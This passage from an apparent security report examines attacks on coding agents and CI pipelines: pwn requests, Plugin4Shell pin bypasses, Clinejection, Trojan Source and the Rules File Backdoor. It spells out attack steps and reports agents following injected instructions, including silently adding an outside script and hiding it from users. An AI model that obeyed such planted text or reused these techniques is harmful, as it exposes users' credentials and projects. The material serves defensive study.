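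Check Point, the researchers' company, reported the problem on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. Cursor didn't mention the flaw in the release notes, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to a server's configuration, even an extra space, now triggers the prompt. The fix they describe covers only the configuration, not the program it starts, so if an approved server runs a script from the repository, an attacker may still be able to change the script without triggering the prompt.

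### Codex hooks

According to Datadog Security Labs, Codex 0.122.0 stopped loading hooks from untrusted projects. Version 0.129.0 introduced a separate review of hooks and began hashing the exact definition of each command hook. Version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at startup.

According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, Codex also skips a hook whose definition has changed since the user reviewed it. The session can continue without the hook, so the user has less reason to rush the approval. Hooks in plugins need the same review, even though the user chose to install the plugin, but hooks that an employer manages centrally don't. Users can also skip the check for a single run with `--dangerously-bypass-hook-trust`, which OpenAI intends for automated systems that have already vetted the hooks.

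One of OpenAI's sample hooks runs a Python script from the repository's `.codex/hooks` directory before each shell command. The hook's definition contains only the command that starts the script, so if a colleague's update changes the script, the definition and its hash stay the same. Datadog confirms that the review doesn't cover the contents of scripts that a hook calls, which is the same gap as in the three-line `.envrc`.

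Codex may have narrowed this gap since then. Daniel Vaughan's *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0* (2026), published later in August than Datadog's report, says that a change to the script also triggers a new review. OpenAI's documentation in May mentioned only changes to the definition. Even if Codex now hashes the script too, the script may load other files that the hash doesn't cover.

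Other agents rely more on folder-level trust. GitHub requires users to trust a workspace before Copilot runs the repository's hooks, and Datadog notes that Claude Code has no hook review like Codex's. If Miasma had added a Codex hook to a trusted project, Codex should have skipped the hook until the user reviewed it.

### Plugin4Shell: a pin that nobody checked

Agent plugins are packages that can contain skills, hooks and tool servers. Users often find them through a marketplace, a catalogue listing where the agent can download each plugin. The marketplace can pin a plugin to a particular Git commit to stop its author from changing it after review. Git identifies a commit by a hash that depends on every file in that version of the repository, so the pin covers the plugin's scripts as well as its settings.

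AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, a September 2026 report by the security company AIR, describes how an attacker could get around these pins in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The agents asked Git for the pinned commit but never checked that they had received it. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) explains the trick in three steps:

1. The attacker creates a branch in the plugin's repository whose name is the same 40 characters as the pinned commit.
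2. They make it the repository's default branch and put malicious code there.
3. The agent asks Git to check out those 40 characters, and Git chooses the branch with that name over the commit.

Gemini CLI first downloaded the right commit and then requested `FETCH_HEAD` from Git, a label that normally refers to the latest download. An attacker could make the label refer to a branch instead by giving the branch that name.

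The attacker has to control the plugin's repository, for example by stealing the maintainer's account. This is plausible, since AIR's earlier research on such takeovers involved 925 skills used by 134,000 agents. For the branch named after a commit to work, the repository must also be on a host that allows such names, which GitHub doesn't. The attack can work even if the marketplace is honest and its reviewers have read every line of the pinned version. AIR calls it "zero-click" because the agent can install the malicious version automatically.

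A single comparison between the pin and the commit Git had checked out would have provided the missing protection. Nix makes this kind of comparison for declared downloads. Codex added a check in version 0.146.0. AIR lists Claude Code 2.1.179, released in June, as fixed, although Digital Matters found no mention of the fix in the release notes. Google told AIR that it wouldn't patch Gemini CLI because it was retiring the program, and AIR reported no fix for Copilot. GitHub's documentation described a pinned Copilot plugin as immune to branch changes, so users had no reason to doubt the pin.

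### Why pinning suits configuration better than prose

A hash is most useful when a file's contents determine what will happen. If a hook's definition names a program already installed on the machine, a reviewer can find out what the program does, and the hook will start the same program tomorrow. But configuration can also point to something that changes. Red Hat (2026) warns that the owner of a remote MCP server can change what it returns without a commit or a review. A plugin that contains the server's address can pass every hash check even when the server sends the model something new.

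Prose instructions often refer to content outside the approved file. Suppose a README tells readers to follow the installation steps on the project's website, and a user approves that version. The website's owner, or someone who has taken over the address, can later replace the steps with malicious ones. The README's hash will stay the same, but an agent that follows the link will read the new page.

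A harness could save a copy of the linked page when the user approves the README and compare the page with that copy on later visits, much as `source_url` checks a remote script. But web pages often change for harmless reasons, such as a new date or menu, so most warnings would be false alarms. A project can avoid this by keeping the steps in the repository, where a hash covers them and colleagues can review changes. The commands in those steps may still download something that changes, such as the latest release of a package.

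The effect of an instruction file also depends on the model that reads it. A hook starts the same command every time, but one model may carry out an ambiguous instruction while another asks the user about it. Someone who approved an AGENTS.md file after watching one model handle it safely can't assume that the model's next version will do the same. Red Hat describes the text of SKILL.md as the only part of a Claude Code plugin with no automated defence.

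Hashing instruction files would still have some value. It could alert a user that a pull had added a Cursor rule like Miasma's, and the harness could keep the new text out of the model's context until someone had read it. But these changes would be harder to review than configuration changes, because the reviewer has to judge what a model might do after reading the text, rather than find out which program a tool server will start and what it does. Most edits to instruction files will also be harmless.

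## GitHub Actions and pull_request_target

Many projects automatically build and test every proposed change, which is called continuous integration, or CI. The usual tool for this on GitHub is GitHub Actions. A project keeps workflow files in its repository, and each one lists commands and the event that triggers them, such as a new pull request. When the event occurs, GitHub runs the commands, normally on a temporary virtual machine.

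Anyone with a GitHub account can copy a public repository (a fork), change the copy and open a pull request. Testing the change means running it, so a project with CI may run a stranger's code without anyone typing a command or answering a trust prompt. Many projects also publish releases through GitHub Actions and store the passwords and publishing tokens there as "secrets" for workflows to use. GitHub gives each run a temporary token, `GITHUB_TOKEN`, for access to the repository.

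### Two triggers with similar names

A workflow that handles pull requests can use the trigger `pull_request` or the trigger `pull_request_target`. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains how they differ when the pull request comes from a fork:

| | `pull_request` | `pull_request_target` |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the workflow file | The project's code with the proposed change merged in | The project's default branch |
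| Code that a plain checkout fetches | The same merged code | The project's default branch |
| `GITHUB_TOKEN` | Read-only | The repository's normal permissions, which may include writing |
| Secrets | None | Those of the repository and its organisation |

With `pull_request`, the fork's author can rewrite the workflow file, so GitHub withholds the project's secrets and gives the workflow a read-only token. A workflow with that token can't add a "needs review" label or post a comment. GitHub added `pull_request_target` in 2020 for such tasks, and it gives the workflow access to secrets and a token that can write. This extra access is reasonable as long as everything the workflow runs comes from the project's default branch.

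The limits on `pull_request` apply only to pull requests from forks. GitHub Security Lab explains that a pull request from a branch in the project's own repository gets the secrets, because whoever created that branch could already write to the repository.

### How a pwn request works

The danger comes from combining the privileged trigger with the fork's code, often for an understandable reason:

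1. A maintainer wants to test pull requests, but the tests need a password for a private package registry. The maintainer chooses `pull_request_target` because it provides secrets.
2. A plain checkout would fetch the project's existing code, so the maintainer points it at the pull request's latest commit instead.
3. The checkout copies the fork's files to the machine. None of them has run yet.
4. The next line of the workflow is `make test` or `npm install`. The Makefile or `package.json` now comes from the fork, so the command runs whatever the attacker put there, with access to the project's secrets and token.

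GitHub calls this a "pwn request", after hacker slang for taking control of something. Gooding (2026), in *GitHub Actions Checkout Now Blocks Risky pull_request_target Checkouts*, notes that the risk has been public since 2021 and that maintainers confuse the trusted workflow file with the untrusted code it runs.

A workflow that runs a fork's code is vulnerable even if it uses no secrets, because that code may be able to read the repository token from memory or disk. GitHub Security Lab considers it safe to search the fork's files or compare them with the original, provided nothing in them can influence what runs.

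Another form of the attack needs no checkout at all. A workflow of the build tool Nx contained this line, which was meant to print the title of a pull request:

`echo "Validating PR title: ${{ github.event.pull_request.title }}"`

GitHub replaces the part in curly brackets with the pull request's title before the shell starts, so the title becomes part of the script. If the title contains a command in the shell's special syntax, the shell runs it. Branch names and comments carry the same risk. The usual fix is to put the title in an environment variable, which the shell can print without interpreting it as code.

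### Ultralytics, December 2024

Attackers compromised Ultralytics, a Python AI library that had almost 60 million downloads at the time (Schneier, 2024, *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack*). They got in through a branch name that a `pull_request_target` workflow inserted into a shell command, according to GitGuardian's *The Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack*.

From there, the attackers planted malicious files in the Actions cache, which stores downloaded packages and other files to speed up later runs. The release workflow used the malicious files to build the package, and anyone who installed it got a program that mined cryptocurrency. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* reports that the first malicious version was available for about 12 hours and the second for one hour.

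On 7 December, the attackers published two more versions using an old token that the project no longer needed but had never revoked. *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), by PyPI, the main Python package registry, shows how provenance attestations helped investigators reconstruct the attack. The first two versions had valid attestations, so investigators could tell that the malicious code had entered through the source or the build. The last two had none, which pointed to a stolen token. The attestations didn't stop anyone from installing the packages.

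### Nx, August 2025

Nx had about 6 million weekly installations when its developers merged the title-checking workflow on 21 August 2025. Someone pointed out the flaw on X that evening, and the team removed the workflow from the main branch the next day. But older branches still had copies. At the time, GitHub ran the `pull_request_target` workflow from the branch the pull request targeted, so an attacker could target an old branch and run the vulnerable workflow.

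The Nx security advisory, which CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, republishes, traces what happened next:

1. On 24 August, the attacker opened a pull request with a command in its title.
2. The command took the run's `GITHUB_TOKEN`, which could write to the repository. It couldn't change the protected main branch, but it could start other workflows.
3. It started the publishing workflow with a malicious commit, which sent the project's npm token to the attacker.
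4. On 26 August, the attacker used that token to publish malicious versions of Nx. npm removed most of them about four hours later.

The Nx team had known that the pull request title could run commands, but it underestimated the danger because the workflow that checked titles had no access to secrets itself.

The malicious Nx versions had a `postinstall` script that searched the victim's computer for credentials and uploaded them to a public repository in the victim's GitHub account. Some victims had never used Nx in a project but had the VS Code extension Nx Console. The extension installed the newest Nx package to check its version, so opening the editor was enough to run the script.

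The script also tried to use AI command-line tools it found on the computer. kfchou reports in *s1ngularity* that the script started Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q with options that turn off their approval prompts. It instructed them to search for text and configuration files and save a list of their locations. Some refused, but many complied. The instructions said not to collect the files' contents, so the request could look like a routine task. An ordinary script can make the same kind of list, so it's unclear how much the AI tools added to the theft.

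The security company Wiz found more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens and about 20,000 leaked files, according to BeyondMachines' *Supply chain attack uses AI tools to compromise Nx developer package*. The malicious packages lacked the provenance attestations that recent Nx versions had. Strumpflohner writes in *S1ngularity* that the missing attestations helped the team detect the attack, but npm also installs packages without attestations.

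GitHub Security Lab still found the vulnerable workflow on two old branches after the incident, when Nx had already begun to require two-factor authentication for publishing.

### Trivy and elementary-data, 2026

In February 2026, TeamPCP, the group that later published the Shai-Hulud worm's source code, used a pwn request against Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security. *Hardening GitHub Actions and CI/CD Against 2026 Supply-Chain Attacks* (Trent, 2026) describes how the group stole a powerful token and kept its access because Aqua didn't replace all the exposed credentials.

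Other projects run Trivy in their own workflows and usually refer to it by a tag, a version label that anyone with write access can move. On 19 March, the attackers moved most of the tags to malicious commits. Workflows that used those tags then ran the attackers' code, which collected secrets from memory and disk. Trent cites estimates that the campaign exposed hundreds of thousands of credentials. Police arrested two suspects in August.

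*De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization* (Fiedler and Larson, 2026) reports that one of the tokens leaked through Trivy led to malicious releases of the Python packages LiteLLM and Telnyx. It also describes an attack in April on another Python package, elementary-data. That package's workflow ran on new comments, through the `issue_comment` trigger, and pasted the comment's text into a shell script. With a single comment, the attacker got a token that could write to the repository and used it to add a malicious file and start a release.

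### Separating the job that runs code from the job with secrets

GitHub Security Lab recommends splitting the work into two workflows. The first uses `pull_request`, so it can build and test the fork's code without secrets. It saves its results in a file called an artifact. When it finishes, the `workflow_run` trigger starts the second workflow. This workflow comes from the default branch and has secrets and write access, but it only downloads the artifact and uses the results, for example to post a comment about the tests.

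The attacker controls everything the first workflow writes, so the second has to treat the artifact as data. In the Lab's example, the artifact contains the pull request number, which the second workflow converts to a numeric type before using it. An attacker could supply the wrong number and send the comment to someone else's pull request, but could not make the workflow run a command this way. If the artifact were a compiled program and the second workflow ran it, the attacker would have access to the secrets.

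A read-only token is a simpler protection. GitHub made it the default for new repositories in February 2023, but the Nx repository was older and still had the previous default. With a read-only token, the Nx attacker could not have created a branch or started the publishing workflow. But this setting doesn't protect secrets that the vulnerable workflow uses, and it wouldn't have stopped the Ultralytics attackers from accessing the cache.

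Maintainers can also approve each pull request before a privileged workflow runs, for example by adding a "safe to test" label. GitHub Security Lab recommends this only as a temporary measure. An attacker can submit harmless code, wait for the label and then push a malicious commit before the workflow starts. Approving a specific commit would prevent this, much as direnv's hash does for `.envrc`. The maintainer would still have to spot any malicious code in the changes, which may include build scripts and test settings.

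GitHub has an approval step for pull requests from outside contributors. Cloud Posse's *Security Update* describes a workflow whose maintainers had wrongly assumed that this step applied to `pull_request_target`. In July 2026, GitHub also began automatically holding suspicious runs in public repositories until maintainers decide whether to release them, as TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) reports.

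### GitHub changes the defaults

Since 8 December 2025, GitHub has always taken `pull_request_target` workflows from the default branch, according to its *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025). Removing a vulnerable workflow from that branch is therefore enough, even if old branches still contain it.

In June 2026, GitHub (2026) released version 7 of `actions/checkout`, the standard step for fetching code. It refuses the most common ways of fetching a fork's code in a privileged workflow. A maintainer can override the refusal, and it doesn't apply if the workflow fetches the code with Git directly or is triggered by a comment. GitHub planned to add the protection to older supported versions in July, but workflows that name an exact version or commit of `actions/checkout` would not receive it automatically. Some of the more careful projects had to update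 by hand because they name an exact commit, which is good protection against moved tags like those in the Trivy attack.

The same month, GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced that workflows an outsider can trigger can no longer write to the default branch's cache. GitHub (2026) also introduced policies that control who can start workflows and which events can trigger them. Administrators can apply one policy to all their repositories, so a single badly written workflow file is less dangerous.

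The biggest change is a default policy that blocks `pull_request_target` in public repositories. GitHub moved the start from 2 November to 2 December 2026 and scheduled two short trials beforehand so that maintainers could see what would break (*pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026). Private repositories are exempt, and a project that needs the trigger can allow it. Fiedler and Larson don't think the maintainers of the compromised projects were careless, because the safe and unsafe versions of a workflow can differ by one line. A safer default helps such maintainers more than another warning in the documentation would.

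These rules would have stopped some of the earlier attacks:

| Attack | How the attacker got in | Would the new defaults have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics | Branch name in a shell command | Yes, the block on the trigger would have, and the read-only cache would have protected the release |
| Nx | Pull request title, through an old branch | Yes, the old workflow would not have run |
| Trivy | Fork's code in a privileged workflow | Yes, the block on the trigger would have |
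| elementary-data | Comment text in a shell command | No, because the workflow used `issue_comment` |

An administrator can also forbid `issue_comment` with a policy, but the default block doesn't include it.

### An issue title takes over an agent

Some projects now run coding agents in CI to answer bug reports or review pull requests. On 21 December 2025, the makers of the coding agent Cline added a workflow that started Claude Code whenever someone opened a GitHub issue (a bug report or request). Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the workflow, which let Claude run shell commands.

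Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, showed how an outsider could get from an issue title to Cline's publishing tokens:

1. The title looks like an error message and says that Claude must install a helper package before it can continue. The package's address appears to belong to Cline's repository but leads to a commit in the attacker's fork.
2. Claude installs the package, and its install hook runs the attacker's code. In Khan's tests on a copy of the repository, Claude Opus 4.5 did this every time.
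3. The code fills the Actions cache with more than 10 gigabytes of junk, so GitHub deletes the older entries. It then saves malicious ones under the names that Cline's nightly release workflow expects.
4. The release workflow loads these files that night, and the attacker's code takes the publishing tokens. The tokens for nightly test versions also worked for normal releases.

The title-checking workflow at Nx put a stranger's text into a shell script, and Cline's workflow put a stranger's text into a prompt. Passing the text through a quoted environment variable stops a shell from running it as code, but prompts have no equivalent protection. Cline could have had the model fetch the title with a tool, because models learn to give tool output less authority. That might have made the attack less reliable, but the model would still have read the attacker's words.

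Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 and got no answer until he published it on 9 February. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) says that the company removed the workflow within 30 minutes and started to replace its tokens, but deleted the wrong npm token. On 17 February, someone used the exposed token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool with a new `postinstall` script.

The script installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. Cline called this harmless because the rest of the package was unchanged, but users got an agent they hadn't asked for, and the attacker could have installed anything. The version was available for about eight hours. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites the security company StepSecurity's count of roughly 4,000 downloads.

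Khan found signs that someone had tampered with Cline's cache between 31 January and 3 February. He couldn't confirm that they got in through the issue workflow, though he considers it the most obvious route.

The triage workflow's token could do little more than read the repository and edit issues, but a list of permissions can understate what an attacker can do when workflows share a cache. GitHub's read-only cache now blocks the third step of the attack by default, but not the first two, so an attacker could still run code on the machine and steal the model's API key.

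Khan advised Cline to stop letting the agent run shell commands or edit files, and to stop using the cache in release workflows. Reading files and posting comments would be enough for triage. Even with only these two abilities, an agent that can read a file containing a secret could copy the secret into a public comment.

### What an agent may hand to a privileged job

GitHub Security Lab's two-workflow pattern relies on the difference between running untrusted files and reading them. An agent weakens that difference because the text it reads can make it run commands. To use the pattern with an agent, a project has to run the model in the unprivileged workflow. The model reads the issue without a shell, write access or publishing tokens and returns its answer, and an ordinary script then does the privileged work.

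The safest answers are ones the script can check against a fixed list. For issue triage, the model could choose one of ten labels, and the script would reject anything else. The script should take the issue number from GitHub, not from the model. A prompt injection could then cause a wrong label but nothing worse, provided no label on the list starts another workflow. If the agent could add a "safe to test" label, for example, an attacker could use the agent to approve their own pull request.

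A written summary is harder to check. If a second model with access to secrets reads it, the summary may pass on the attacker's instructions, so it deserves no more trust than a program built from a fork. Posting the summary as a comment is less risky if no privileged agent reads the discussion and no workflow pastes the comment into a shell. But people may trust a malicious link or install command more when it comes from the project's account.

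The model's API key is also a secret, which makes complete separation difficult. GitHub withholds secrets from a fork's `pull_request` workflow, so an agent there can't use a key stored in the repository's secrets. This gives maintainers a reason to choose `pull_request_target` for AI reviews. A better arrangement is to keep the key in a proxy outside the machine, as Anthropic's cloud service does with its network secrets, and limit how much the agent can spend.

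An agent that fixes bugs has to pass code to the privileged script. The script can save the proposed change without running it, refuse edits to workflow files and project configuration, and open a pull request for a person to review. It should open the pull request from a fork. If the change is on a branch in the main repository, GitHub may treat it as a trusted contributor's work and run its tests with the project's secrets, even though a stranger's issue shaped the code.

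## Trojan Source and invisible text in agent rules files

An attacker can write a file whose displayed text differs from its stored characters. A maintainer reviewing an agent's pull request sees only the displayed text, while a compiler or language model processes the stored characters. Researchers demonstrated this with source code in 2021 and later with the instruction files that coding agents read.

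### Code that displays in one order and runs in another

The Unicode standard gives a number to each character in the world's writing systems. Because Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, it also includes invisible direction controls, which change the display order of the characters around them. Most compilers accept these controls inside comments and strings (text that a program handles as data) and otherwise ignore them.

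Boucher and Anderson, in *Trojan Source*, showed in 2021 that an attacker can use direction controls to write code that looks correct on screen but does something else when it runs. One of their harmless examples is a short Python function that takes money out of a bank account:

1. Alice has 100 in her account, and the program calls the function to take out 50.
2. The function begins with a description of its purpose between two sets of quotation marks. Python doesn't act on this description.
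3. In the file, the description ends with a direction control and the closing quotation marks. The command `return`, which ends a function, follows on the same line.
4. The direction control makes the screen swap the last pieces of the line. `return` now appears before the closing quotation marks, as if it were the last word of the description.
5. A reviewer sees a description followed by a subtraction. Python reaches `return` first and never subtracts anything, so Alice still has 100.

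The same method can put a security check inside a comment, where it looks like working code but never runs. It can also lengthen a string so that a comparison fails.

The attack worked in all 12 languages that Boucher and Anderson tested, including C, Java, JavaScript, Python, Rust and Bash. Solidity, a language for blockchain programs, had a defence that missed some of the controls. Direction controls usually survive copying and pasting, so a developer can add them to a project by pasting sample code from a forum. Many editors colour comments differently from code, but whether this revealed the trick depended on the editor and the attack.

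### Should the compiler or the editor warn?

Boucher and Anderson began telling software makers about the Trojan Source flaw on 25 July 2021 and kept it from the public for 99 days. Of the 19 companies and organisations they contacted, nine committed to releasing a fix. Some closed the report immediately because it didn't resemble a familiar kind of flaw. Eleven had bug bounty programmes, but only five paid.

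The main products responded in different ways:

| Software | Response |
|---|---|
| Rust compiler | Rejects files that contain the controls, unless the developer turns the check off |
| GCC, a C and C++ compiler | Warns about misuse by default |
| LLVM, the project behind the Clang compiler | Added a check to its separate linter, but no compiler warning, because of performance |
| Java | No change, because the team considered this a problem for editors |
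| GitHub, Bitbucket and GitLab | Display the controls as visible codes |
| VS Code and Emacs | Highlight the controls or suspicious uses of them |

GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) also announced a banner on affected files. Users can ignore the banner if they put the control characters there on purpose. The language specifications hadn't changed when Boucher and Anderson published the 2023 version of their paper.

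Russ Cox, then technical lead of the Go language, argued in *On “Trojan Source” Attacks* (2021) against changing compilers to block these attacks. Many other programs also act on text files that can contain comments or strings. Rust's compiler had started to reject bidirectional control characters, but an attacker could probably still use them in Cargo's settings file, `Cargo.toml`. Makefiles, Dockerfiles and `package.json` had the same problem. Cox thought it made more sense to fix code review tools and editors, since most projects use one review tool and a few editors.

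Boucher and Anderson answered this kind of objection by arguing that compilers already warn about other well-known dangers, and that a compiler check also protects developers whose editors don't show the hidden characters. A project can use both protections for source code, but agent instruction files have to rely on Cox's solution because no compiler checks AGENTS.md before a model reads it.

There is little evidence that attackers used the trick before it was published. The Rust Security Response WG's *Security advisory for rustc (CVE-2021-42574)* (2021) reports that a search of every package version published in Rust's registry found five packages containing the controls, none of which used them maliciously. GitHub searched more than a billion changes to public code on behalf of Boucher and Anderson and found 7,444 matches, of which 98.8% were false alarms. Some of the rest used the controls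 to make JavaScript harder to read, which isn't necessarily malicious.

A language model receives characters in their stored order, as a compiler does, so direction controls are mainly a risk to the person supervising an agent. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) warns that the administrator command a person approves may differ from the one shown on the screen. A harness can prevent this by displaying the controls as codes in its approval prompts.

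### Look-alike letters

Boucher and Anderson also defined two functions whose names both look like `sayHello`. One name contains the Latin letter H, and the other a Cyrillic letter that looks the same but has a different Unicode code point. An attacker could use this method to replace a function that processes passwords with a look-alike that also leaks them.

"Trojan Source" includes working examples of the look-alike character attack in ten of the languages it covers, though GCC rejected the code. Rust's compiler accepted it but warned about the mixture of alphabets, as it already did before the disclosure. VS Code and GitLab now highlight possible look-alike characters as well as characters that control text direction.

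In May 2025, a contributor to curl replaced a letter in a pull request with a look-alike. None of the project's reviewers or automated tests noticed, according to Slashdot's *Curl Warns GitHub About 'Malicious Unicode' Security Issue*. The same trick could alter an installation command in a README, since changing one letter in a web address can send a download to a different site.

curl's founder added an automated check of every character sequence in the repository, as Daniel Stenberg's *Detecting malicious Unicode* explains. GitHub had introduced a warning about hidden characters two weeks earlier, but this didn't help because a look-alike letter is visible. In an update to the post, Stenberg (2025) reported that GitHub was working on a fix.

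### The Rules File Backdoor

Some characters don't appear on the screen. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, and 130 were invisible in all three. Other programs may display some of those 130.

Tag characters are particularly useful to an attacker because they can spell out whole sentences invisibly. This Unicode block has an invisible counterpart for each ordinary English letter, digit and punctuation mark. A language model processes text as tokens, which are numbered pieces of text, and invisible characters can become tokens too.

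*New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) demonstrates an attack that Pillar Security calls the Rules File Backdoor, which uses invisible characters. The researchers wrote a rules file, a type of agent instruction file, that appeared to contain harmless advice on writing web pages. It also contained hidden instructions for the agent to add a script from an outside site to every file. According to SC Media, the hidden text included a claim that the script was necessary for security and part of company policy. It also included an instruction not to mention the script to the user.

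The researchers then asked Cursor to create a simple web page. Cursor added the script and didn't mention it in its reply, and Copilot did the same in a second demonstration. The hidden characters didn't show on GitHub's pull request pages either, so an attacker could propose a seemingly harmless improvement to a popular project's rules. Anyone who copied the project would also copy the hidden instructions.

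Karliner showed that the attack was possible but published no success rates. The article's list of references contains a harmless example of hidden text. The title of one link is followed by a request, written in invisible tag characters, for an AI reader to print emoji and tell a joke about getting hacked. A person reading the page in a browser sees only the title.

Pillar reported the attack to Cursor on 26 February 2025. Cursor answered that the risk was the users' responsibility, and kept that position after Pillar sent more details. GitHub replied in March that users are responsible for reviewing Copilot's suggestions before accepting them. This is reasonable for the added script, which was visible in the finished page. But a user who removed it would still not see the instruction behind it, and the agent could add the script again in the next session.

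On 1 May, GitHub (2025) announced a warning for files that contain hidden Unicode text, and referred readers to Pillar's research. The warning appears on github.com, and GitHub advises users who see it to open the file in an editor that highlights the characters, such as VS Code. A developer who clones a project and starts an agent in a terminal may never see the warning or the highlighting.

### How often models follow invisible text

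*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) measured how readily five models follow invisible instructions. Each test combined a trivia question with a hidden request to give a different answer. Half of the requests used tag characters, and the others used two zero-width characters as the ones and zeros of a binary code. Some tests let the model run Python code, and some gave it hints about how to decode the text.

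The table gives the share of answers that followed the hidden request, averaged over the tests with and without hints:

| Model | Without Python | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |

Python made such a difference because the models could write a short program to decode the characters. But the high figures also depend on the hints. Without hints, models followed at most 1.1% of the hidden requests when they had no tools, and 0–11% when they could run Python. With both Python and hints, the rate reached 98–100% for the most susceptible combinations of model and code.

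The results also depended on how Graves hid the text. When the models had tools and hints, Claude Opus 4 followed every request hidden in tag characters. GPT-5.2 followed almost none of those requests, but it followed about 70% of the ones hidden in zero-width characters. An attacker who doesn't know which model will read a file can hide the request both ways.

Graves therefore treats the high figures as a measure of what models can decode, and the low ones as a better guide to what an attacker who controls only a document could achieve. A malicious rules file may fall between the two, because coding agents can normally run code and the file's author could include a decoding hint in the visible text. The hint might make a reviewer suspicious, since an ordinary style guide wouldn't explain how to decode invisible characters. All five models now have successors.

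Attackers on GitHub seem to prefer a simpler method than invisible text. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) examined the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories and found invisible Unicode in 1,777 of them, or 0.09%. Nearly all of it was legitimate, such as characters that Persian spelling or emoji require. Only one README used it to give agents instructions, which were to praise a particular contributor's work and keep this secret.

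Most hidden instructions were in HTML comments, which GitHub leaves out when it displays a page but which an agent receives if it reads the raw file. One README had a comment with instructions for any coding agent to download a project, start a container and train a model "without asking the user for confirmation". Unlike Pillar's hidden text, these comments are written in ordinary letters, so anyone who opens the file in a text editor can see them.

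Nakibly and Babo also searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments and found 43 attacks on agents. In this search they looked only for HTML comments, so they could have missed attacks that used invisible Unicode. Nineteen of the attacks tried to steal secrets, and others tried to make an agent approve something or do unrelated work. In November 2026, 34 of the 43 were still online with the hidden text intact, some in issues that maintainers had already closed.

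The researchers then gave the 43 attacks to five more recent models with simulated tools. Four models never carried out the hidden instructions. The fifth, OpenAI's small and fast gpt-5.6-luna, fully or partly carried out eight of the attacks (19%). After the researchers removed the HTML comments, none of the models carried out the instructions. The researchers tested each attack only once on each model, and the setup only approximated the projects' real agents.

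Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer to 22 of the 43 items, so the attack failed, but the maintainer's task also remained undone. That might satisfy an attacker who only wants to disrupt a project's agent.

### GlassWorm and character filters

Invisible characters can also hide ordinary malware, which can run without a model following its instructions. GlassWorm, a worm that researchers discovered in October 2025, spread through VS Code extensions on the Open VSX marketplace. iTnews' *Hidden "Glassworm" malware spreads through infected VS Code extensions* reports that the worm compromised seven extensions on 17 October. Endor Labs puts total downloads of the campaign's extensions at more than 35,000.

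The worm stole npm and GitHub credentials and used them to infect more packages and extensions, according to SecurityWeek. It also targeted 49 cryptocurrency extensions. Developers with automatic updates turned on could receive the malicious version without doing anything, according to heise online's *Dangerous and invisible worm found in Visual Studio Code extensions*. In November, ThaiCERT's *Warning to VSCode Users* (2025) reported three more infected extensions with over 10,000 downloads.

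GlassWorm hid its code in variation selectors, which normally choose between forms of a character, such as a plain symbol and a colourful emoji. Reviewers saw what looked like blank lines. Endor Labs notes that the warnings introduced after Trojan Source covered a different class of characters. An editor that warns about direction controls could therefore still show nothing unusual in a GlassWorm extension.

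JavaScript can't run variation selectors as commands, so the malware also needs visible code to turn them back into a program. A scanner can look for that code even if it doesn't recognise the hidden characters. Graves suggests checking agents in a similar way, by flagging any program a model writes to decode invisible text.

A filter that removes every invisible character would damage legitimate text, because some Indic scripts and many emoji need zero-width characters. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the original text with a cleaned version and raising an alert if control characters have disappeared. It also recommends showing invisible characters as visible codes in anything that resembles code. This would let a reviewer distinguish an emoji from a hidden paragraph without changing the file.

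HTML comments are harder to filter because many projects use them to guide their own agents. Two thirds of the hidden AI-related text that Nakibly and Babo found in issues, pull requests and comments was of this kind. They recommend removing hidden text written by outsiders and keeping hidden text written by the project's members and bots. This doesn't help a developer who has just cloned a stranger's repository, because the project's members may be the attackers. For such a project, a harness could show the user all hidden text before the model reads it.

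### Instructions in plain view

Removing hidden text doesn't make a model less likely to follow the text that remains. gpt-5.6-luna carried out none of the attacks after the researchers deleted the hidden comments, but only because it no longer received the instructions. The other four models resisted the same attacks with the comments left in.

Some successful attacks have used only ordinary text, which a character filter would have let through unchanged. In Khan's tests on a copy of Cline's repository, a fully visible issue title made Claude install a malicious package. The instruction to run a script in Miasma's Cursor rule was also written in ordinary letters.

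People can also miss malicious text that is visible. Reviewers in one experiment overlooked malicious instructions that were visible in READMEs. Cox gives an older example from event-stream, an npm package that an attacker took over. The attacker put the malicious code only in a minified file, JavaScript compressed into a form that few people read. The developers of Copay, a cryptocurrency wallet that used the package, missed it when they updated their dependencies.

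Making hidden text visible is still worthwhile, because even a careful reviewer can't question an instruction that doesn't appear on the screen. It also forces attackers to write something that looks plausible, though this isn't difficult for setup instructions. A request to install a helper package looks normal in a README, and a character filter or a hurried reviewer could easily let it through.

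## Experiments with coding agents that follow setup documentation

Demonstrations such as the Rules File Backdoor show that an attack on a coding agent can work but give little idea of how often it would. During 2026, several research teams measured this by giving agents projects with harmful or suspicious setup steps. AI companies have since released stronger models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so the exact rates are already out of date, though the differences between kinds of attack may last longer.

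### A README that asks for a private file

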